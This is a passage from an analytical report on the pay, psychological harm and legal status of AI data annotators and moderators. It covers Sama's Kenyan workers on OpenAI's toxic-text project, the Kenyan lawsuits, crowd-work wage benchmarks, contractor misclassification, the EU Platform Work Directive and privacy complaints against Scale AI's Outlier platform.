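| Agent who exceeded every target | Up to $1.44 an hour |
| Quality analyst who met every target | Up to $2 an hour |

An agent could therefore earn at most 12 cents an hour more, or 9%, by performing well, and up to another 56 cents by being promoted. The bonus for explicit content added much more than good performance did, at about 41% of the basic salary, or 39 cents an hour over 20 nine-hour shifts a month.

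Kenya has no single minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Agents took home less than that even with the bonus, although the comparison is rough because their pay is reported after tax and the minimum is presumably before tax.

Sama disputed several of these figures, and OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

| Question | Annotators and documents | Sama | OpenAI |
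|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Set no productivity targets |
| Hourly take-home pay | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama managed pay |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two people said they were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time | Understood that one-to-one counselling was available |

Sama would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74, so its range may include more senior staff than the annotators Perrigo described. The workload figures are harder to reconcile. An annotator who labelled 250 passages a shift would have had just over two minutes for each, enough to read about 540 words if they took no breaks and spent no time choosing a label. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, so people who labelled 250 a day must have had mostly short passages or skimmed. At 70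 a shift, they would have had almost eight minutes per passage. Sama may have quoted the official requirement, while the annotators described what managers expected in practice.

### What the client's fee reveals

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the annotators took home. Sama said the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. An outsourcing company normally uses its fee to cover taxes, recruitment, training and sales as well, and keeps the rest as profit.

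Higher wages would have added little to the price. Doubling an agent's take-home pay of $1.32 an hour would have cost another $1.32 plus tax, and raising the fee by about 11% would have covered most of that. This was a small sum for OpenAI, which was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion by January 2023.

The gap does not show how much profit Sama made, and the two hourly figures may not cover the same hours. OpenAI said the contracts were worth about $150,000 in the end, which pays for 12,000 hours at $12.50. If 36 people had worked full shifts for the four months from November to March, they would have worked nearly 26,000 hours. Sama would then have received less than $6 an hour, about four times an agent's pay rather than the nine times implied by $12.50. Alternatively, the team may have worked fewer hours on the contracts because it started small or spent part of its time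 on other clients' work.

### How the project ended

In February 2022, Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate pilot. OpenAI paid $787.50 for the 1,400 images Sama delivered, some of which were classed as child sexual abuse in a billing document. Sama said that OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

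Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Managers gave staff a second explanation for the cancellation, that TIME had just published an exposé of Sama's work for Facebook.

Ending the work protected the annotators from further exposure to harmful content, but most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One recalled their response when managers said that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such content: "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

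### Evidence of psychological harm

All four people Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. These interviews cannot establish how common such harm was, because they covered only four people, all of whom had agreed to speak to a journalist.

The more systematic evidence concerns content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Sama employed moderators for Facebook in Nairobi until early 2023. The psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya examined 140 of them for a lawsuit against Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, about a year after they had stopped moderating, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) reports that 81% of those examined had severe or extremely severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD),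 an illness in which people relive traumatic events and avoid reminders of them. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills. Kanyanya, who heads mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, concluded that moderating was the main cause.

These clinical diagnoses are stronger evidence than a self-report questionnaire. But the people examined were suing, so they were probably more distressed than the average moderator, and their lawyers submitted the results to support the claim. Press accounts mention no assessment from before the job and no comparison group, such as Sama employees who labelled harmless pictures. Unemployment and the lawsuit could have made symptoms worse, and some of the moderators were migrants who had also lost their work permits.

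The choice of which litigants to examine cannot explain the whole result. About 185 moderators sued, and even if the 45 or so whom Kanyanya did not examine were all healthy, 61% of the group had severe PTSD. The diagnoses are good evidence that many moderators were seriously ill, but they do not measure a new annotator's risk. Moderators also watched videos of killings and rapes, while OpenAI's annotators read text, which may be less harmful or may do harm more slowly.

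A better study would compare people newly recruited to harmful and harmless projects at the same company, with the same pay and targets. It would assess them before they start, while they work and after they leave.

### The Kenyan cases in 2025 and 2026

Kenyan courts have not yet decided who is responsible. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, and 183 others followed in March 2023, according to a 2026 summary of the litigation by Nothias, a researcher at New York University. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it and that it did not employ the moderators. A judge provisionally called Meta their "true employer", and in June 2023 the court ordered it to provide psychiatric care while the case continued. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to proceed.

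allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the labour court was due to rule on both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings. Naftali Wambalo, one of the moderators, called the delay "a profound failure". Meta and its contractors deny the claims and say that professionals looked after the moderators' mental health.

A newer lawsuit concerns AI training directly. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, describes allegations by 30 former Sama workers who labelled images, video and sound for Meta, some of it recorded by Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. One says that everything on his screen on the first day was sexual, that this was not in his job description, and that he was given a confidentiality agreement to sign when he protested. Such recordings could expose the people filmed and distress the people who watch them.

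If the allegations are true, Sama's staff were still exposed to such material after the company changed its business in 2023. It had announced that it would give up moderation and language work and concentrate on labelling images and video. In April 2026, it planned to lay off more than 1,100 people after its contract with Meta ended, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026).

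The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, has called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. Kenyan legislators have instead considered a bill that could limit outsourcing companies' liability. Tech workers challenged the bill in the High Court in 2025, arguing that the Senate had passed it unconstitutionally, according to Nderi (2025) in *Kenya*.

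### Can higher pay make harmful work fair?

Miners and deep-sea fishers accept danger for extra money, and few people would ban this outright. If annotators may do the same, Sama was right to pay them extra, as the standard of compensation for harm requires. The objections concern the size and form of the bonus, and whether the annotators had a real choice.

An agent who stayed on the project for four months received about $280 in bonuses for explicit content, or $70 a month. A year's basic salary was $2,040. If more than about 14% of agents became too ill to work for a year, the whole group's bonuses would not have covered those agents' lost basic pay, let alone treatment or compensation for suffering. Nobody knows the risk for this group, but if it was close to the rate among the moderators who sued, the bonus was far too small.

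A bonus also compensates people poorly because everyone receives the same amount, though some become much sicker than others. Insurance that covers treatment and lost earnings directs the money to those who need it, but neither a bonus nor insurance undoes the harm if treatment fails. The moderators' medical cover was reportedly about 50,000 shillings ($390), which they argue was inadequate.

Annotators can't make an informed choice unless they know what they will see. One Facebook moderator said his interviewers gave no warning, and on his first day he watched a video of five men being killed with machetes. He stayed because he did not want to lose the job. Stanford HAI describes a Mechanical Turk worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide. Confidentiality agreements make such surprises more likely, because former workers cannot warn applicants. Odongo adds that these agreements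 can discourage people from telling a therapist what caused their symptoms.

Financial pressure weakens annotators' consent to harmful work, even when the warning is clear. Such work is sometimes the best-paid option they have. Kenyan outsourcing companies also "bench" staff, suspending them without pay but keeping them on call, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*. Annotators who expect to be benched after refusing a project have little freedom to refuse.

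A larger bonus is harder for a poor person to turn down, but keeping pay low would leave annotators with the same risk and less money. A better way to ease the financial pressure to stay is to reduce how much pay they lose by leaving. Sama's annotators lost about 29% of their pay when they moved off the OpenAI project. If they had kept the bonus for, say, three months after a transfer, anyone who felt unwell could have asked to move without an immediate loss.

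In their court papers, the moderators compare about $2.20 an hour in Kenya with $18 to $20 for similar work abroad. An employer can defend part of that gap by pointing to local living costs, and perhaps to cheaper treatment in Nairobi. But if part of the wage is meant to compensate for suffering, it is hard to explain why a Kenyan should receive about an eighth as much as an American for the same suffering.

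Higher pay can make harmful work fairer for people who know what it involves, can leave without losing their livelihood and will get treatment if they need it. If any of these conditions is missing, higher pay still improves the workers' terms but doesn't make them fair.

### Rotation, limits, skipping and paid recovery

OpenAI said it had understood that annotators could refuse work without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited. Employers often propose these measures, and each can fail in practice.

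Rotating annotators between harmful and harmless projects spreads the exposure among more people without reducing the total. For example, sharing 12,000 abusive passages a month among 36 annotators instead of 12 reduces the number each person reads from 1,000 to about 333. Rotation helps if people recover between turns or if harm rises steeply with exposure. It could do damage if a single passage can traumatise someone, because three times as many people would be at risk.

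**Exposure limits** can cap hours or items. A cap on hours achieves little if managers also raise the target for items reviewed. According to Odongo, Facebook's moderators in Nairobi at first had 70 seconds for each item and later 50, so they could see 40% more items in the same number of hours. A client that pays for a limit should ask for records of both hours and items.

Annotators who have the right to skip items may not use it. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), annotators labelling comments on news articles could skip any article for personal reasons, but none did. They may have found the comments bearable, or they may have felt that skipping would look bad. Annotators with a daily target have another reason not to skip, unless skipped items count towards it. Annotators also have to read part of a passage before they know they want to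 avoid it, so a warning on each item would make the right to skip more useful.

Paid recovery time has to come with a lower labelling target. An annotator expected to label 200 passages in nine hours falls 11 behind during a half-hour counselling session. That fits what Perrigo's interviewees complained about, that pressure to be productive kept them from attending.

Sama's later record shows that such support can easily lose its value. Fairwork (2025), a research project based at Oxford that rates working conditions, interviewed 32 current and recent Sama workers in Kenya and Uganda. Some said that compulsory wellness sessions could fall outside paid hours. Sama then changed its overtime policy to count the sessions as working time, and added work-related mental illness to its sickness and injury policy. According to documents in the 2026 lawsuit, a seven-hour schedule with 28 minutes for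 well-being and 46 minutes of breaks later became one of nearly eight and a half hours with 30 minutes of breaks.

The 32 workers were not a representative sample because Sama refused to allow access to its sites or a survey of all staff. Fairwork scored the company three out of ten, down from five in 2023, partly because it gave no credit for promises Sama had not carried out. Sama had raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238), about what an agent on the OpenAI project had earned with the bonus for explicit content. Fairwork considers this less than a living wage because Sama's calculation leaves out the cost of feeding dependants.

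This evidence does not show whether the measures prevent illness. Fairwork assessed policies and what workers said about them, not symptoms. Robertson's group at Stanford suggested blurring graphic images, telling people in advance what a project involves and letting them transfer to less toxic work, but did not test these ideas. An employer could test exposure limits by randomly assigning teams to two or four hours of harmful material a day at the same pay, and having an independent clinician assess everyone before the project and several months afterwards. Until someone runs such a trial, a low limit and guaranteed treatment are sensible precautions, because annotators suffer most of the harm if support fails.

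### Do annotators' labels change as they go on?

Harmful material could also affect the labels, if tired or numbed annotators start to let abuse pass. Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), describes a study in which annotators became significantly less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as they completed more items, though the effect was small.

Trauma is one possible explanation, but the study did not establish it as the cause. After 30 vicious posts, a merely rude one may seem mild. Annotators may also learn what counts as hateful and correct an early habit of applying the label too often. Some may be tired or bored and find it easier to answer "no".

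The design of a task can make it even easier to answer "no". In the study of news comments, annotators had to answer two more questions about a comment only when they marked it as hateful rather than harmless. Survey researchers have long known that people give false answers to avoid follow-up questions. Beck similarly found that annotators checking figures extracted by AI were less likely to flag an error if they then had to supply the correct value.

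Labels can also shift when the material stays the same. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Because the order of two questions produced a gap of seven percentage points, a small decline over the course of a task is weak evidence of psychological injury.

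Researchers could separate the explanations by showing the same passages early to some annotators and late to others, and giving half the annotators a paid break midway. A third group could sort harmless text. If its members also said "yes" less often as they went on, fatigue or boredom would be a more likely cause than distress. Researchers would also need to measure symptoms to link the decline to trauma.

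The findings also provide little evidence about people who read abuse in nine-hour shifts for months. Perrigo gives no accuracy figures for Sama's labels, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the labels became less reliable late in a shift or late in the project. A client can limit the effect of any decline by giving each annotator the passages in a different random order, so that no passage is always labelled last. It can also repeat a few early passages near the end of a shift. An annotator who judges them more leniently the second time may need a break, whatever the cause.

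## Who sets the minimum: research codes, platform policies and labour law

A wage that meets the minimum in one country can be a small fraction of the minimum in another. For *CROSSNEWS-UA*, Dementieva, Sukhodolskaya and Fraser (2025) paid crowd workers 26 cents to compare two news articles. They used Ukraine's minimum wage, then $1.12 an hour, as their benchmark. All three work in Munich, where the minimum was about 12 times as high.

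The crowd workers came from Toloka, an online platform. They compared Ukrainian articles with others in Ukrainian, Polish, Russian or English, judged whether the people, place, time and events matched, and explained their answer about the events. The data were not sensitive. The articles were public, and the researchers used an AI model to remove distressing ones because Toloka restricts such content.

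NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has a stricter rule on pay. Under its checklist for authors, workers should be paid at least the minimum wage in the country of the data collector. If the data collector is the research team, the benchmark for a Munich project is the German minimum. But the conference's code of ethics refers to the minimum in the region where the work is done, which would permit paying the Ukrainian minimum for work done in Ukraine. The CrowdWorkSheets project aimed higher than either minimum, at a living wage of $25 an hour.

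### The price of one batch

Dementieva and colleagues collected three labels for each of 500 pairs of articles, and a label took 9.06 minutes on average:

500 × 3 × 9.06 minutes = 13,590 minutes, or 226.5 hours

The table converts Germany's 2024 minimum of €12.41 at $1.08 to the euro.

| Standard | Hourly pay | Pay per label | Cost of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's minimum wage | $1.12 | $0.17 | $254 |
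| Actual rate for accepted labels | $1.72 | $0.26 | $390 |
| Germany's minimum wage | $13.40 | $2.02 | $3,035 |
| Living wage of $25 | $25.00 | $3.78 | $5,663 |

The main argument for judging pay against Ukraine's minimum wage rather than Germany's is that the same budget pays for more data in a language that AI researchers have neglected. At the German minimum, $390 would have paid for labels on 64 pairs instead of 500. The actual rate of $1.72 an hour was also about 50% above Ukraine's legal minimum.

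Under the German benchmark, annotators earn the same for the same labels wherever they live, which removes the financial reason to recruit in the poorest places. It is also easier to apply, because it depends on the team's own country, and a team may not know where its annotators live. Dementieva and colleagues selected annotators by language tests, so some may have lived in Poland or Germany, where $1.72 an hour was far below the minimum wage.

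The $25 target presumably reflects American living costs, and in much of Ukraine it would pay for far more than a decent standard of living. A team that wants to pay a living wage would have to calculate it for each place its annotators live.

Some pay fell below even the Ukrainian minimum, which the average rate does not show. When an annotator's label lost the majority vote but had a useful comment, the researchers paid 15 cents, or 99 cents an hour at the average pace. If the sums in their budget exclude platform fees, they imply about 870 such payments and roughly 1,250 for accepted labels. An annotator who submitted the median 52 labels, with 31 accepted and 21 paid at the lower rate, would have earned $11.21 for 7.85 hours' work, or $1.43 an hour. Training was unpaid, and two hours of it would have reduced the hourly wage to $1.14.

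Annotators could appeal against rejections, and they did so in fewer than 10% of cases, which Dementieva and colleagues take as a sign that their quality checks worked. But someone who had already received 15 cents could recover only 11 cents by appealing, which is six minutes' pay at the Ukrainian minimum wage, so many people may have accepted rejections they considered wrong. Annotators rated the project 4.98 out of 5 on a form that asked about pay. That suggests the terms compared well with other work available to them, although people who found the rate insulting would probably not have taken part.

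### What the platforms require

For several years, Prolific has required at least $8 (£6) an hour and recommended $12 (£9). At $8 an hour, each news comparison would have cost $1.21, nearly five times what the Munich team paid on Toloka. Amazon Mechanical Turk has traditionally set a minimum of one cent per task, with no hourly minimum.

An hourly floor works only if the client estimates the time correctly. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, paid Americans on Prolific $12 an hour to rate chatbot answers. Half read the answers, taking 79 seconds per comparison on average, and half listened, taking 136 seconds. If the researchers had set a single fee based on the readers' pace, the listeners would have earned $6.97 an hour, below Prolific's floor.

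Unpaid time creates a similar gap on platforms that advertise higher rates. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers in five countries on Scale AI's Outlier platform said they weren't paid for most training and meetings. Counting all their hours, a language worker in Portugal estimated earning about $4 an hour and a worker in the United States less than $5. These two estimates don't show what a typical Outlier worker earns, but they show why a minimum rate for tasks is not enough.

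Prolific sets the same general minimum for beginners and doctors. Researchers who need scarce skills pay far more than that, as Cecil and Freedman did for general practitioners, so the minimum matters mainly to people without specialist credentials.

### Why fair pay does not replace ethical review

Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Fair Pay* that researchers who use crowd workers tend to treat ethics as a question of wages and overlook the risks of the task. A well-paid annotator may still read something traumatic, reveal private information in an answer or belong to a vulnerable group without the researcher knowing.

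Part of the problem is how American research rules define a human subject. The definition covers living people about whom a researcher gathers information. A team that pays someone to label tweets may conclude that it is gathering information about the tweets, and that no review is necessary. Shmueli and colleagues reply that the people who wrote these rules did not have online crowd work in mind. They recommend assessing each task by the three principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of American research ethics:

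- **Respect for persons:** Annotators should know what they will see and be free to stop.
- **Beneficence:** Researchers should reduce possible harm and weigh what remains against the benefits.
- **Justice:** The people who bear the risks should not be chosen merely because they are cheap or easy to recruit.

They also advise researchers to let an ethics board decide whether a project is exempt from full review, instead of deciding for themselves.

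Higher pay may make ethics review more necessary, because it can make a distressing task harder to refuse, as with the bonus for the Kenyan annotators. An ethics board can ask whether the task needs the distressing material at all, which wage rules don't cover. Broukhim and colleagues had an ethics board's approval for a minimal-risk study, and they removed offensive and upsetting recordings before anyone heard them.

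Reviewing every labelling task should delay harmless work, such as drawing boxes around cars, only briefly, because university boards can usually exempt such projects quickly. A more serious limitation is that these boards have no authority over most commercial annotation, where much of the harmful material is.

### How contractor status removes the legal minimum

US federal law entitles most employees to at least $7.25 an hour, and to one and a half times their normal pay for hours beyond 40 a week. Independent contractors have neither right, because the law treats them as businesses that set their own prices.

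Suppose that an annotator earns $20 an hour for 45 hours of tasks in a week and spends another ten hours in compulsory training and meetings:

Contractor with unpaid training: 45 × $20 = $900, or $16.36 an hour

Employee: (40 × $20) + (15 × $30) = $1,250, or $22.73 an hour

The contractor loses $350 even though the effective hourly wage is more than twice the federal minimum. Employee status would also entitle the American Outlier worker who estimated earning less than $5 an hour to the minimum wage.

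Under federal law, courts decide whether a worker is an employee or a contractor by looking at the economic reality of the relationship, whatever the contract calls the worker. No single factor is decisive. Courts consider how far the company controls the work, whether workers can increase their profit through their own decisions, how much each side has invested, how permanent the relationship is, how much skill and initiative the work takes, and how central it is to the company's business.

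Annotation has features of both employment and independent contracting. Annotators often choose their hours and work for several platforms, which favours contractor status. But a platform may set the price, dictate the method in long guidelines, record the screen and remove people without appeal. A lawyer who writes rubrics between clients looks more like an independent business than a generalist who depends on one platform for rent does, so two people on the same project could have different legal claims.

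California's usual test is harder for companies to pass. A worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside the company's usual business, and has an independent trade in that kind of work. The second condition is clearly difficult for a company whose business is selling labelled data.

Workers have accused the largest platforms of misclassifying them. In December 2024, Steve McKinney, who had worked through Outlier, sued Scale AI in San Francisco, alleging that it misclassified and underpaid its workers. Scale said it complied with the law. In January 2025, other contractors sued the company over psychological harm from violent and disturbing material. A May 2025 misclassification suit against Surge AI included claims about unpaid training, and Mercor's contractors have also alleged misclassification.

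These suits depend first on whether the workers are employees or contractors. If they are contractors, unpaid training may be lawful, however low it pushes their hourly earnings. A settlement could compensate them without deciding their status, and the next group of annotators would have to argue it again. GlobalLogic's raters had less need to argue about status, because many were employees and their complaints were about retaliation.

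### What the EU directive changes

The European Union has tried to make such cases easier for workers. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that people who work through a platform are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that one in five platform workers has the wrong employment status.

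The directive also regulates the software that manages workers. Platforms must tell people how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can contest significant decisions and ask for a human to review them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and give workers a private channel to communicate. These rules would help with complaints like those of the contractors Mercor locked out of the Musen project.

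The directive covers work done entirely online, although most public discussion of it concerns couriers and drivers. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) includes microtaskers, who do very short online jobs, among the remote workers whom platforms manage by algorithm. The directive applies to work performed in the EU even when the platform is based elsewhere, so it can cover an annotator in Portugal who works on Outlier. It does not cover annotators in Kenya or Bangladesh, even if a European company buys their labels. It would make little difference to German student assistants, who already have employment contracts with their universities.

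Specialists who are genuinely self-employed would not become entitled to a minimum wage, although the rules on automated decisions and personal data also protect them.

The directive does not set a wage. A reclassified annotator gets whatever minimum national law provides, which was €13.90 an hour in Germany in 2026. Italy has traditionally relied on collective agreements instead of a single legal minimum, so an Italian annotator would need an agreement that covers data work.

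EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli count eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

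An annotator in one of the late countries generally cannot sue a private platform for breaking the directive, because a directive binds governments, and companies have to follow the national laws that implement it. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a different directive. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions warn some countries plan to weaken existing labour law when they implement the directive.

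Companies can also avoid the rules by using intermediaries. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses food-delivery platforms in Germany that rely on subcontractors. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly, and the paper supports a ban on subcontracted labour. Annotation has the same structure, with a data company and sometimes a staffing agency between the developer and the worker. A direct-employment rule would make it clearer who owes the wages, but it could also lead clients to buy labels from outside Europe, since annotation is much easier to move abroad than food delivery.

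### The international convention of June 2026

A worldwide standard could reduce that incentive. In June 2026, the International Labour Conference, where governments, employers and unions set labour standards for the United Nations, adopted its first convention on platform work. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it. Under the usual terms, it would come into force 12 months after the second ratification, so it could not bind any country before June 2027.

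Member states of the International Labour Organization must normally put a new convention before their legislatures within 12 to 18 months, but they do not have to ratify it. The annotators with the most to gain live in countries that compete for outsourced work, and their governments may fear losing that work to neighbours that do not ratify. They have less reason to fear this if large buyers of labels require the same conditions from suppliers everywhere.

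### Surveillance at Outlier

Data protection law already applies throughout the EU, and it gives annotators rights whether they are employees or contractors. On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb used it to file five complaints against Scale AI on behalf of Outlier workers. It filed two with the Austrian regulator and one each with the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands.

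In noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the group alleges that the platform tracks its workers invasively and makes them pass biometric checks in order to earn money. It puts the number of Outlier workers at more than 900,000. The complaints name individual workers and make three allegations, as described by Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*:

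- Scale placed advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices.
- It required repeated identity checks through a company called Persona.
- It did not answer workers' requests for their own data.

The Dutch complaint includes a recording of one worker's network traffic from 22 May 2026 that shows connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies. According to the French complaint, a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing, and contacted its servers every few seconds. A lawyer at noyb questioned why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks someone is working on.

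Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, obtains workers' consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). A spokesperson added that a separate tool, which records time and screen activity on some projects, runs only if contributors choose to activate it. No regulator had ruled when the complaints became public. Because Scale has no main office in the EU, the four regulators can reach different conclusions.

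Paying by experience gives a platform a legitimate reason to check workers' identity. If a doctor's account earns five times as much as a generalist's, the doctor can profit by letting somebody else use it, and the client then pays for expertise it does not receive. That is a good reason to compare a worker's selfie with an identity document, but not to send data about their tasks to an advertising network. Consent is also a weak defence if workers who refuse lose their income, since European law requires that consent be freely given.

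The new platform directive would restrict some monitoring more directly. Haász notes that it prohibits platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. It also prohibits them from collecting data when people are not working or offering to work, and from identifying people by searching a biometric database. Platforms may still check a worker's face against that worker's own earlier photograph.

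The unanswered data requests could matter for wages as well as privacy. A platform that logs activity every few seconds may hold good evidence of how long people spend reading instructions, waiting for tasks and redoing rejected work. Annotators currently have to estimate these hours from memory. With the platform's records, they could calculate their effective hourly wage and perhaps use it to claim unpaid wages.

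### How much more should experience earn?

A minimum wage can narrow the pay gap between beginners and specialists, but it does not determine how large that gap should be. Suppose a project pays crowd workers $1.72 an hour and graduates $15. If a research code raises the crowd workers' pay to $13.40 and the graduates' pay stays the same, the graduate premium falls from about 770% to 12%. The team might then have trouble recruiting graduates, or it might find that it did not need to pay them so much more.

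Salary scales, such as the German one for student assistants, raise pay with experience. Employers usually set these scales themselves or negotiate them with unions, which are harder for contractors to organise. Competition law treats contractors as separate businesses, so an agreement among them to charge the same rates can count as price-fixing. Since 2022, European Commission guidelines have allowed self-employed people who work alone through platforms to negotiate collectively over their conditions, but American contractors have much less protection.

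European equal-pay law comes closest to a general rule. An EU directive, which member states had to adopt by June 2026, requires employers to justify pay differences between men and women in equivalent jobs with objective criteria, including skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. An annotation company could use these criteria to explain why a radiologist earns more than a generalist, or why someone who reads violent text earns more than someone who labels cars. But the law protects employees against sex discrimination, and does not set a value on a medical degree or ten years' practice.

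Conferences could make such differences easier to judge by requiring authors to report each group's pay, the hours it covers and the reason for any premium. Many papers still omit pay. Dementieva and colleagues published their rates, average times and spending, so readers can work out that some of the labelling paid less than the minimum wage the team had chosen.
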